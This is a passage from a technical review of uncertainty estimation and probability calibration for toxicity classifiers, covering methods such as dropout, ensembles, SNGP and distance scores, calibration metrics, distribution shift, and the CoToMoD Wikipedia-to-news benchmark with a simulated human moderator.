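| ToxiGen | 76.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw | 72.9 | 94.0 | 70.5 | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
| Davidson | 896.7 | 932.5 | 896.3 | 887.1 | 912.9 | 878.3 |
| Implicit Hate | 441.4 | 426.3 | 416.2 | 380.2 | 386.1 | 386.0 |

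The hybrid has the lowest total in nine of the ten comparisons, but its advantage over the better of the other two scores is always smaller than the standard deviation of its own results over five training runs. Its clearer benefit is that it protects teams from choosing a bad score, since they rarely know in advance which one will fail. With BERT on Jigsaw, the DDU density score had a total of 223.8, three times that of closeness to 0.5, while a hybrid of the two had 74.5.

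The hybrid adds less than 5% to the running time, while an ensemble of five models adds 400%. With ELECTRA, the hybrid beat the ensemble on ParaDetox, but on Implicit Hate only the ensemble clearly beat a score based on how close the predicted probability is to 0.5.

None of these tests trains a classifier on one dataset and applies it to another. To see whether shift within each dataset mattered, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell training texts from test texts by their hidden features. The hybrid tended to help least where the two sets were easy to tell apart. With DDU as its distance component, it improved the result by 11% on ToxiGen, where the sets were indistinguishable, and by 0.02% on Implicit Hate, where they differed noticeably. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that under a large shift most errors occur on unfamiliar texts, which distance scores already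 handle well. But Jigsaw's training and test sets also differed noticeably, and DDU alone did much worse there than closeness to 0.5 with both language models, which counts against this explanation. It is therefore unclear why the hybrid helps less under shift, which is when a site would need it most.

The table below compares what the methods cost.

| Method | Preparation | Cost per comment | What raises the uncertainty |
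|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p), one model | None | One pass | A score near 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network uses dropout | 10 to 20 passes | An average near 0.5, or disagreement between passes |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10 training runs | 5 to 10 passes | An average near 0.5, or disagreement between networks |
| SNGP | Training with two changes to the network | About one pass | A score near 0.5, or distance from the training data |
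| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the training data | One pass and a short calculation | Distance from the training data |
| Hybrid | As for Mahalanobis, plus tuning on labeled data | Less than 5% more than one pass | Distance, or a score near 0.5 |

### Finding errors and recognizing another source

Researchers use uncertainty scores to find predictions that are likely to be wrong and to recognize inputs that come from a different source than the training data, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A score can be good at one and poor at the other. Suppose a site opens a new forum, and the classifier misjudges 600 of the forum's first 10,000 comments. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would mark all 10,000 as unfamiliar, which would not help moderators find the 600 errors.

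In *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) measured the two abilities separately. On a task of predicting people's occupations from short biographies, dropout and the hybrid method found errors better than plain confidence did, but distance and density scores usually did not. Kuzmin and colleagues suggest this was because the test set contained few unfamiliar biographies for those scores to detect. On a tweet sentiment task, no method found errors better than plain confidence did, except in classifiers that one bias-reduction technique had made unusually unreliable.

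*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* shows how impressive source detection can look. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3 to write imitations of the unfamiliar texts that a classifier might receive. They trained Llama-2, a smaller model, to sort texts into toxic, non-toxic and unfamiliar. The familiar texts were Civil Comments, and the unfamiliar ones in the tests came from four other datasets. The table shows how many unfamiliar texts each method accepted as familiar, at a cutoff that accepts 95% of Civil Comments. The last column gives the detector's accuracy at telling toxic from non-toxic Civil Comments. An ordinary two-class version was 92.0% accurate at this task.

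| Unfamiliar texts | Accepted by plain confidence | Accepted by the detector | Detector's accuracy on Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 100% | 0% | 93.0% |
| Python programming problems | 100% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 92.3% | 10.2% | 90.0% |
| ToxiGen statements | 92.8% | 12.7% | 89.3% |

The perfect results on mathematics and programming have little relevance to comment moderation. Few people post school mathematics problems under news articles, and a simple rule could probably find most of those that appear. The problems are also harmless, so a toxicity classifier that confidently labels them non-toxic is right. Plain confidence fails completely at detecting their source, but the classifier may be making no errors that a moderator would need to correct. Abbas and colleagues instead have in mind a system that receives many kinds of requests,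 which could recognize mathematics and code and skip the resource-intensive filters for harmful content.

ToxiGen is a more relevant test because toxicity classifiers often misjudge its veiled statements. Abbas and colleagues also used it to check whether their detector reduces errors. They mixed Civil Comments with ToxiGen statements and removed the 20% of texts each method ranked as most doubtful. Their detector removed 60% of the ToxiGen statements, compared with 34% for DICE, a score computed from the ordinary classifier's outputs. The error rate on the remaining texts was also much lower.

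This result may not hold on a real site, because the detector had trained on imitations of the kind of text in the test, and a site can't always predict what will arrive. Some of the ability transfers, since a detector trained on imitations of ToxiGen and mathematics problems also recognized every programming problem. ToxiGen is machine-written, like the imitations, so the detector may have learned partly to recognize machine-written text. Abbas and colleagues also used only Civil Comments with a rater fraction of 0 or above 0.6, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would mistake disputed news comments for unfamiliar text.

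A test closer to a moderator's needs would use comments from another news site or forum and measure whether misclassified comments get higher uncertainty scores than correctly classified ones.

### A multilingual comparison from 2026

Khallaf and Sharoff ran a test of this kind, although their task was to tell complex sentences from simple ones. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian, and tested it on the same collection and two others. One paired Wikipedia articles with articles from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, and the other paired Spanish news with simplified versions. Macro F1 was 0.83 on the original collection and 0.68 and 0.67 on the new ones.

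The table shows how many points of macro F1 the classifier gained when it made no prediction for the 15% of sentences with the highest uncertainty. If the uncertainty score is good, most of the skipped sentences are ones the classifier would have gotten wrong, so the gain is large.

| Test data | One model's confidence | Dropout average | Mahalanobis distance | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original collection | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
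| English, encyclopedias | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| French, encyclopedias | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Spanish, encyclopedias | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Catalan, encyclopedias | −0.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Spanish, news | −0.2 | 2.8 | −3.1 | −2.3 |

On the original English data, one pass through the network worked as well as 20 passes with dropout. On the new collections, dropout did better than one pass in every comparison, and its advantage was largest for English and Catalan encyclopedias and for Spanish news. The news results are very uncertain because that test had only 334 sentences and the gains had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points across training runs.

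Distance scores did poorly on unfamiliar data, which researchers designed them to handle. Khallaf and Sharoff rate Mahalanobis distance as the most consistent score overall on the original collection, but it was less useful than dropout on every new one. This may be because nearly every sentence in a new collection is far from the training data, so distance no longer separates the sentences the classifier gets wrong from those it gets right.

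These results don't show that dropout is the best choice for toxicity classifiers. The comparison left out deep ensembles and SNGP. Complex and simple sentences were also about equally common in the new collections, whereas toxic comments are rare. When Kivlichan and colleagues compared dropout, ensembles and SNGP on Wikipedia and news comments, no method was best on every measure.

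## Checking and correcting the uncertainty score

The probabilities behind an uncertainty score should match how often people label the comments toxic. The score should also be higher for the classifier's wrong decisions than for its right ones. These properties need separate measures, because a classifier can do well on one and fail completely on the other.

### Stated and observed frequencies

Suppose a classifier scores 100 comments, and raters then find that 20 of them are toxic. The results below are invented.

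| Toxicity score | Comments | Toxic | Observed toxic share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed toxic share against the score. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal. Three of the four points here lie below it, so those scores are too high. Real scores take many values, so the tester first sorts them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point per bin.

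Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of comments in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of comments in bin) × |average score − observed toxic share|

For the table, this is 0.60 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.05.

Many researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, instead compare the classifier's confidence (the larger of its two class probabilities) with its accuracy. This version of ECE is only 0.01 on the same 100 comments. It groups scores of 0.30 and 0.70 together because both mean a confidence of 0.70. The classifier is right on 16 of the 20 comments at 0.30 and 5 of the 10 at 0.70, which is 70% overall. Its accuracy therefore matches its confidence, although it overstates toxicity in both groups. Researchers should state which version they use.

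Small samples inflate ECE because it ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences can't cancel out. In a bin of ten comments with an accurate score of 0.30, the observed share of toxic comments will differ from 0.30 by 0.11 on average. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small version of BERT on 160,000 Civil Comments. Its ECE was 0.013 on the whole test set but between 0.039 and 0.144 on comments that mention each of eight identities. The highest figure comes from 83 comments sorted into 15 bins, so much of it may be chance. Surana compared each group with the 18,217 comments that mention no identity, and the bootstrap intervals for the difference in ECE all exclude zero. But a small group would tend to have a higher ECE even if the classifier were equally well calibrated on both. A fairer comparison would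 use random samples of 83 comments from the larger group.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is 1 for toxic comments and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (score − label)²

A toxic comment with a score of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a non-toxic one adds 0.81. The average for the table is 0.109, and lower is better. Ovadia and colleagues give a formula that splits the score into three parts:

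Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160. Resolution (0.058) is the credit for separating comments into groups with different toxic shares, and reliability (0.007) is the penalty for the gaps in the table.

The split shows why a score with low ECE may not be useful. Suppose another model gives all 100 comments a score of 0.20, the base rate. Its stated and observed frequencies match exactly, so its ECE is 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, because every toxic comment ties with every non-toxic one, and its resolution is zero, so its Brier score is 0.160. The classifier in the table has an AUROC of 0.85 and a better Brier score, but it would rank below this model on ECE alone. To avoid this, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss (the penalty used in training) as its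 main measures and ECE as a secondary one.

Brier scores are hard to compare across datasets because the score from predicting the base rate for every comment depends on how many comments are toxic. It is 0.087 on a dataset where 9.6% of comments are toxic and 0.024 on one where 2.5% are. A Brier score of 0.03 would be good on the first dataset but worse than predicting the base rate on the second.

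### Ranking the errors

Kivlichan and colleagues measure ranking by treating the uncertainty score as a detector of the classifier's mistakes. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.5 produces 14 wrong decisions. If a comment counts as uncertain when p(1 − p) is above 0.2, the 30 comments with scores of 0.30 or 0.70 are uncertain.

| | Uncertain | Certain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 9 | 5 | 14 |
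| Right decision | 21 | 65 | 86 |

The precision of the uncertainty score is 9/30, or 0.30, so 30% of the decisions marked as uncertain are wrong. Its recall is 9/14, or 0.64, so it marks 64% of the wrong decisions as uncertain. Changing the cutoff for "uncertain" changes both. Calibration AUROC and Calibration AUPRC summarize the results over all cutoffs, as AUROC and AUPRC do for toxicity. Despite their names, they measure only how well the uncertainty scores rank wrong decisions above correct ones.

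Calibration AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. In the example it is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for a random uncertainty score. Calibration AUPRC is 0.26, compared with 0.14 for a random score, since 14% of the decisions are wrong.

Calibration AUPRC depends on how common errors are. Suppose the classifier makes the same 14 errors but five times as many right decisions, with the same mix of scores. Wrong decisions still rank above right ones just as often, so Calibration AUROC stays at 0.74. But the uncertain decisions now include 105 right ones instead of 21, and Calibration AUPRC falls to 0.07. Kivlichan and colleagues' classifiers show the same pattern. They made errors less often on the news comments than on the Wikipedia comments, and their Calibration AUROC was higher but their Calibration AUPRC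 was lower. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a lower Calibration AUPRC, so this metric should be reported with the error rate.

A risk-coverage curve shows how the classifier's error rate changes as it leaves more of the most uncertain comments undecided. Coverage is the share of comments it still decides, and risk is its error rate on those. In the example, risk falls from 14% at full coverage to 7% at 70% coverage, where 5 errors remain among 70 comments. A perfect uncertainty ranking would remove all 14 errors by 86% coverage.

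Surana's classifier did much better than this overall. Its error rate was 5.35% at full coverage, 2.41% at 90% and 0.75% at 70%, so the most uncertain 30% of comments contained about nine tenths of the errors. But on comments that mention white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more at every coverage level. This figure is rough because there were only 276 such comments, but some of the errors were clearly confident. One harmless comment condemning the Nazis in Charlottesville had a score of 0.88. Separate risk-coverage curves for each group can reveal such a problem even when the overall curve looks excellent.

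Researchers also reduce the curve to a single number. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) reports the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, and the coverage a classifier can reach at a fixed accuracy. Both numbers improve if the classifier makes fewer errors, even if its uncertainty score is no better at ranking them.

### Majority labels and rater fractions

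The calculations so far treat each comment as either toxic or not, but raters often disagree. Suppose 70% of a very large panel calls each of 100 comments toxic, so every majority label is "toxic". A classifier that scores each comment 0.70 matches the rater fraction exactly, but its ECE against the majority labels is 0.30. A classifier that scores each comment 1.00 has an ECE of 0 against the majority labels but overestimates the rater fraction by 0.30.

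Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found this conflict in a dataset where 100 people judged how the meanings of each pair of sentences were related. An ideal classifier that outputs the exact share of votes for each answer always picks the majority answer, but its ECE was 0.25, worse than an ordinary language model's 0.14. Temperature scaling, a correction explained below, cut the ordinary model's ECE to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human votes only from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset contains only items that had divided earlier annotators, so the conflict would be smaller in a typical stream of comments, most of which nearly everyone finds harmless.

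The right target for the score depends on who makes the final decision. If a panel's majority decides, the score should match the majority label. But many sites leave the decision to a single moderator. If moderators judge as the raters do, the chance that a moderator calls a comment toxic equals the fraction of raters who called it toxic. For the "Brilliant edit, genius" remark, that chance is 0.60, so a single moderator would disagree with hiding it 40% of the time.

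The fraction of raters who would call a comment toxic is hard to estimate for individual comments. If the true fraction is 0.60, an estimate from four raters is typically off by about 0.24, compared with 0.05 for 100 raters. Khurana and colleagues trained hate-speech classifiers on the votes of one to five raters per post. Those classifiers had slightly better ECE and Brier scores than classifiers trained on majority labels, but they were still confident about many posts on which raters disagreed.

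Small panels are still good enough to check calibration, because the errors in individual fractions tend to cancel when a tester averages many comments in a bin. They also leave Brier comparisons fair. With n raters per comment, the expected squared difference is:

(score − true fraction)² + true fraction × (1 − true fraction) / n

The last term doesn't contain the score, so it is the same for every classifier tested on the same comments.

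### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If the probabilities are wrong, a team can correct them without retraining the network. Temperature scaling divides every f(x) by a constant T before the sigmoid. The team chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on labeled comments held out of training. A T of 2 turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75 and a score of 0.10 into 0.25, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. Because T is the only number to estimate, the method needs relatively few labels.

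Temperature scaling corrects scores that are too extreme, but not scores that are too high overall. In the invented table, a T of 1.5 would improve the 0.90 group by lowering its score to 0.81, close to the observed 0.80. But it would also raise 0.30 to 0.36, further from the observed 0.20, and 0.05 to 0.12. Platt scaling can shift the scores as well as stretch them, because it replaces f(x) with a·f(x) + b and estimates both a and b.

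Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any step function that never decreases. In the table, it would replace the four scores with the observed shares of 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. If the observed shares had been 0.60 at a score of 0.70 and 0.50 at 0.90, it would have merged the two groups and given both 0.55. Isotonic regression needs more labels than temperature scaling because each step depends only on the comments in its own range, and high scores are rare.

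A team can get more from its labels by sampling extra comments from the rare score ranges. This doesn't distort the correction, which depends only on the toxic share at each score. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* sampled about 1,150 comments each from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in roughly this way, had five people label each comment, and fitted a separate Platt curve for each platform. A team would need to reweight such a sample to estimate the site's base rate from it.

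None of these corrections reverses the toxicity ranking of any two comments. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. The corrections can change the uncertainty ranking somewhat, because shifting the scores changes which comments are closest to 0.5. In the example, isotonic regression moves the 0.70 group, where half the decisions are wrong, to 0.50, which puts it at the front of the queue. Calibration AUROC rises from 0.74 to 0.76.

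The labels used for the correction determine what the corrected score means. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures either to majority labels or to the full distribution of human votes and measured how well the results matched the votes. Fitting to majority labels gave a worse match in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the same was true of isotonic regression. In the language tests, the temperature that best matched the votes was two to three and a half times the one fitted to majority labels. For one large model, the Brier score against the votes was 0.318 when fitted to majority labels and 0.265 when fitted to votes. But Dogah fitted the vote-based temperature to half of the test dataset and the majority-label temperature to a separate validation set. The language test items came from the same deliberately divisive collection that Baan and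 colleagues used, so part of the difference probably comes from the change of data.

A correction can also be right on average but wrong for every group. For example, comments that score 0.90 might be toxic 85% of the time on one site and 95% of the time on another. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares ordinary isotonic regression on pooled data with a version that minimizes the squared error in the worst group. On Civil Comments, the pooled version raised accuracy across demographic groups from 63.7% to 77.0%, and the worst-group version raised it to 79.0%, so most of the gain came from the simpler correction. A single temperature can leave a group uncorrected. In Surana's results, the best T was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged, because the classifier was already well calibrated on the comments without identity mentions,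 and these made up 91% of the test set.

### Why a correction can fail on new data

A correction fitted on Wikipedia comments works on another site only if comments with the same score are toxic equally often on both sites. *Privacy Preserving Recalibration under Domain Shift* (2020) defines calibration as a property of the classifier and the data distribution together.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* explains how the toxic share at a given score can change even if raters would judge every comment the same way. Suppose the Wikipedia comments that score 0.50 are half sarcastic jokes, 30% of which are toxic, and half veiled insults, 70% of which are toxic. Half of the comments are toxic overall, so the score is accurate. If jokes make up 90% of the comments with that score on another forum, and each type is toxic at the same rate as before, only 34% are toxic. Reweighting the labeled Wikipedia comments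 to resemble the forum's could fix this, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that the method requires the source data to cover whatever appears in the new data, so it can't help with "lampfish" if the word never occurs on Wikipedia.

The best-known evidence that temperature scaling can fail comes from Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who fitted temperatures on ordinary images and then distorted the test images. ECE was low for mild distortions but rose significantly as the distortions became stronger. When they replaced some of the input values at random in a test on advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

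Newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that corrections improved calibration on mildly distorted images but could worsen it under severe shifts. The performance gap between temperature scaling and more flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, also narrowed as the shift grew. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier calibrated on two collections of digit images had an ECE of 1.5% on those collections and 16.2% on a third.

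These experiments use images and clicks, so they don't show how large the effect is for comments. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* provides more direct evidence. On all three platforms, fewer than half of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.5 were toxic, and the share was higher on YouTube than on the other two. In May 2022, Perspective also began to return much lower scores for many comments, so a correction fitted before that date no longer applied, even to the same comments.

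### Correcting for a different base rate

If only the base rate has changed, a team can correct the scores without fitting a new curve. It multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones, which is 0.24 for a move from a base rate of 9.6% to 2.5%, and then converts the result back to a score:

new score = new odds / (1 + new odds)

A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so the new odds are 0.24 and the new score is 0.24/1.24, or about 0.19. A comment now needs an original score of at least 0.81 to stay above a threshold of 0.5. Comments with original scores between 0.50 and 0.81 change from toxic to non-toxic, and those near 0.81 become the most uncertain.

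An accurate correction requires a good estimate of the new base rate. If a team labels 1,000 random comments and finds 25 toxic ones, the 95% interval for the base rate is 1.7% to 3.7%, and the corrected score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.26. The labeling rule matters even more. A cutoff of 0.5 gives Civil Comments a base rate of 8.0%, which would change a score of 0.50 to 0.45.

The correction also assumes that p(x|y), the mix of texts within each class, is unchanged. A new kind of abuse breaks this assumption. Suppose 500 comments on a forum score 0.03, and 125 of them use "lampfish" as an insult, so at least 25% of the 500 are toxic. The correction for a base rate of 2.5% lowers their score from 0.03 to 0.007, although 0.03 was already far too low.

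There are methods that estimate the new base rate without labels, but they depend on similar assumptions. One treats the new scores as a mixture of the old score distributions for toxic and non-toxic comments, and finds the proportions that fit best. Another keeps the old calibration curve and averages the corrected scores. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* compares them on simulated data with a weak classifier:

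| What stayed the same in the simulation | True share | Mixture estimate | Estimate from the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score distribution within each class | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption added at most about 7 percentage points of error. On the real comments, estimates based on a stable calibration curve changed little when Perspective's scores dropped in May 2022, while the mixture estimates fell sharply. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer the stable curve for toxicity. But a method that assumes a stable curve tends to understate any change. The test also followed the same platforms over time, so it doesn't show that a curve from Wikipedia would hold on a news site.

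A team can check which assumption is closer to the truth by scoring and labeling several hundred comments from the new site, then comparing the calibration curve and the distribution of scores within each class with those from the old source. If both have changed, the team should fit a new correction on part of the sample and test it on the rest.

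## A full test: trained on Wikipedia, used on news comments

Kivlichan and colleagues call their benchmark CoToMoD, short for Collaborative Toxicity Moderation in the Wild. It tests a classifier on comments from its training source and from another source, and then tests how well it works with a moderator who can check only some of its decisions. They fine-tuned BERT on Wikipedia comments, tested it on other Wikipedia comments, and then ran it unchanged on news comments from the Civil Comments archive. *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Google Research's paper on the code library behind the benchmark, lists 159,571 comments for training. The whole Wikipedia corpus has 223,549, so about 64,000 were left for the in-domain test.

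The study compares five ways of producing the score: a plain BERT model, Monte Carlo dropout with 10 passes, a deep ensemble of 10 models, SNGP, and an ensemble of SNGP models. Kivlichan and colleagues trained each with two penalties, the usual cross-entropy and focal loss. Every published number is an average over ten runs, but the tables don't give the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether a small difference between two methods is more than chance.

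### The plain model on both sources

The table shows results for the plain model with the ordinary penalty. The last two columns give the no-skill values. For the Brier score and ECE, these come from giving every comment the base rate as its score.

| Measure | Wikipedia | News comments | No skill, Wikipedia | No skill, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.780 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUPRC | 0.802 | 0.669 | 0.096 | 0.025 |
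| Accuracy | 0.923 | 0.963 | 0.904 | 0.975 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.087 | 0.025 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration AUROC | 0.923 | 0.941 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibration AUPRC | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.077 | 0.037 |

The classifier is much worse at ranking comments by toxicity on the news sites than on Wikipedia. If we pick a toxic and a non-toxic comment at random, the non-toxic one gets the higher score 3% of the time on Wikipedia and 22% of the time on the news sites. Yet accuracy, the Brier score and ECE are all better on the news sites.

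They improve because toxic comments are rarer in the news data. BERT gets 37 out of 1,000 news comments wrong, compared with 77 out of 1,000 on Wikipedia. But only 25 of the 1,000 news comments are toxic, so a program that never flags anything would make 25 errors, fewer than BERT. Even if BERT missed every toxic comment, at least 12 of its 37 errors must be harmless comments that it flagged. On Wikipedia, the same program would make 96 errors, so BERT is clearly better there.

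The Brier scores follow the same pattern. On Wikipedia, BERT's Brier score is 37% lower than the score from predicting the base rate for every comment. On the news sites, BERT's score is 0.0246 and the base-rate score is 0.0245. BERT's probabilities for news comments are therefore no better on average than predicting 0.025 for every comment, although they still contain information about which comments are worse.

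The low ECE means even less, since predicting the base rate for every comment would give an ECE of 0. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a later study from Google, left toxicity datasets out of its ECE comparison for a similar reason.

Calibration AUPRC falls from 0.405 on Wikipedia to 0.358 on the news comments, which Kivlichan and colleagues describe as a noticeable drop in calibration. But errors are about half as common on the news comments, and rarer errors lower this measure even if the uncertainty score ranks them equally well. Calibration AUPRC is about 5 times the no-skill value on Wikipedia and nearly 10 times on the news comments, and Calibration AUROC also rises. By these figures, the uncertainty score ranks wrong decisions above right ones at least as well on the news comments as on Wikipedia.

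The study has no BERT model trained on news comments, so it can't show how much of the fall in AUROC comes from the shift and how much from news comments being harder to classify. A result from Yadav suggests difficulty isn't the main cause. A simple model based on word frequencies, trained on about 142,000 Civil Comments, reached an AUROC of 0.91 on a sample that overrepresents disputed comments. The samples differ, but a much weaker type of model did far better when its training and test comments came from the same source.

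### Published figures that don't agree

The study's text gives the fall in AUROC as about 0.28, but its tables show a fall of 0.19 for the plain model and between 0.17 and 0.20 for all ten combinations of method and penalty, so 0.19 is the figure to use. The reported fall of about 0.13 in AUPRC matches the tables.

The study also attributes the improvement in accuracy to toxic comments being "slightly less rare" in Civil Comments. By its own counts, they are much rarer there, at 2.5% compared with 9.6%. The explanation works only if toxic comments are rarer, and another passage states the difference correctly.

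A third problem appears when we combine the plain model's figures for the news comments:

- An AUROC of 0.780 means that, for the average toxic comment, 22% of the non-toxic comments have a higher score.
- Only 3.7% of all decisions are wrong, so at most 3.8% of the non-toxic comments can score above 0.5.
- For the average toxic comment, then, at least 18% of the non-toxic comments score higher than it does but below 0.5. The classifier is right about these comments and wrong about the toxic one, but it is more uncertain about them.
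- With a base rate of 2.5%, this puts at least 12% of all pairs of a wrong and a right decision in the wrong order, so Calibration AUROC can't be higher than 0.88.

The published value is 0.94. The conflict is larger with focal loss, where the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.78 but the published value is again 0.94.

The figures would be consistent if more news comments were counted as toxic for the AUROC than for the accuracy, for example by including comments that only a minority of raters objected to. That would also explain the remark that toxic comments are less rare. This is only a guess, but if it is right, part of the fall in AUROC comes from a looser definition of "toxic", and the no-skill AUPRC for the news comments is well above 0.025. The fall of 0.19 is therefore a rough estimate of how much the ranking worsens.

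### Focal loss

When toxic comments are rare, most of the training data consists of harmless comments that the network soon learns to recognize. Each one adds little to the total penalty, but there are so many that together they can dominate training. Focal loss reduces their weight. If q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the penalty changes from −log(q) to:

focal penalty = −(1 − q)^γ × log(q)

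The constant γ controls how strongly the penalty is weighted toward difficult comments, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary penalty. The table uses γ = 2, a common choice, to compare an easy harmless comment with a toxic comment that the model gets wrong.

| Comment | Score | q | Ordinary penalty | Focal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, easy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.00013 |
| Toxic, missed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.59 |

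The missed comment counts 23 times as much as the easy one under the ordinary penalty, and about 4,600 times as much under focal loss.

The disadvantage is that the score with the smallest average focal penalty is no longer the true probability. With γ = 2, that score is 0.25 for a comment with a 5% chance of being toxic and 0.75 for one with a 95% chance. Focal loss thus pulls scores toward 0.5. The study's reliability diagrams show this pattern for the plain model, whose scores were too high below 0.5 and too low above it.

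The next table compares the two penalties on the news comments, for the plain model and for SNGP.

| Measure on news comments | Plain, ordinary | Plain, focal | SNGP, ordinary | SNGP, focal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.780 | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.800 |
| AUPRC | 0.669 | 0.677 | 0.667 | 0.682 |
| Accuracy | 0.963 | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| Brier score | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| ECE | 0.013 | 0.197 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
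| Calibration AUROC | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| Calibration AUPRC | 0.358 | 0.302 | 0.366 | 0.318 |

Focal loss improved the ranking of news comments and raised accuracy above the 97.5% achieved by flagging nothing. On Wikipedia, it left AUROC unchanged but raised the plain model's accuracy from 92.3% to 94.8%. However, it made the predicted probabilities worse. The plain model's ECE on the news comments rose to 0.197, and its Brier score became clearly worse than the score from predicting the base rate for every comment.

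Kivlichan and colleagues also count the lower Calibration AUPRC as a drawback. Much of that drop probably comes from focal loss making errors rarer, since Calibration AUROC didn't fall. A team that uses the scores only to sort comments would lose little by training with focal loss. If it also reads the scores as probabilities, it would need to recalibrate them using labeled comments from the new site, or use SNGP, whose scores stayed close to the observed frequencies.

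### Differences between the uncertainty methods

All five methods lost about the same amount of AUROC on the news comments. These are the results with the ordinary penalty:

| Method | AUROC, Wikipedia | AUROC, news | AUPRC, news | Calibration AUPRC, Wikipedia | Calibration AUPRC, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.973 | 0.780 | 0.669 | 0.405 | 0.358 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.673 | 0.402 | 0.371 |
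| Deep ensemble | 0.974 | 0.785 | 0.674 | 0.405 | 0.348 |
| SNGP | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.667 | 0.406 | 0.366 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.974 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.416 | 0.366 |

The best and worst methods differ by 0.015 in AUROC on the news comments, less than a tenth of the drop caused by moving from Wikipedia to news comments. An ensemble of ten models takes ten times as much compute to train and run as the plain model and raises AUROC by 0.005. Switching the plain model to focal loss raises it by 0.022 and needs no extra compute to run.

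The methods differ more in how well they identify errors. Calibration AUPRC on the news comments ranges from 0.348 to 0.371, a spread about half as large as the plain model's drop from Wikipedia to the news sites. Dropout scored highest, and it also had the highest Calibration AUROC (0.950) and the fewest errors of the five methods, so its lead doesn't come from having more errors to find. The deep ensemble had the best AUROC but a lower Calibration AUPRC than the plain model.

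SNGP is the method designed to recognize unfamiliar comments. With the ordinary penalty, it ranked news comments slightly less well than the plain model did, but it was somewhat better at identifying errors. One possible reason for the modest result is that news comments use mostly ordinary English, so few may be far from the training data in the network's hidden features.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, found similarly small differences in accuracy between BERT sentiment classifiers. A deep ensemble was 93.0% accurate and dropout 92.6%. The ensemble did best overall, while dropout improved only the detection of texts from other sources. But to save computing time, the ensemble used one shared BERT and trained only three separate output parts, so the test provides little evidence about ensembles of complete networks.

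### Adding a moderator

In the second half of the study, a moderator checks a fixed share of the comments, and the classifier labels the rest. Kivlichan and colleagues simulated this by replacing the classifier's label with the correct one for each reviewed comment. They tried eight review fractions, from 0.1% to 20%.

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have gotten wrong. If a moderator reads 200 comments and has to correct 80, review efficiency is 0.40. Review effectiveness is the share of all the classifier's errors that the moderator corrects. These two measures are the precision and recall that Calibration AUPRC summarizes.

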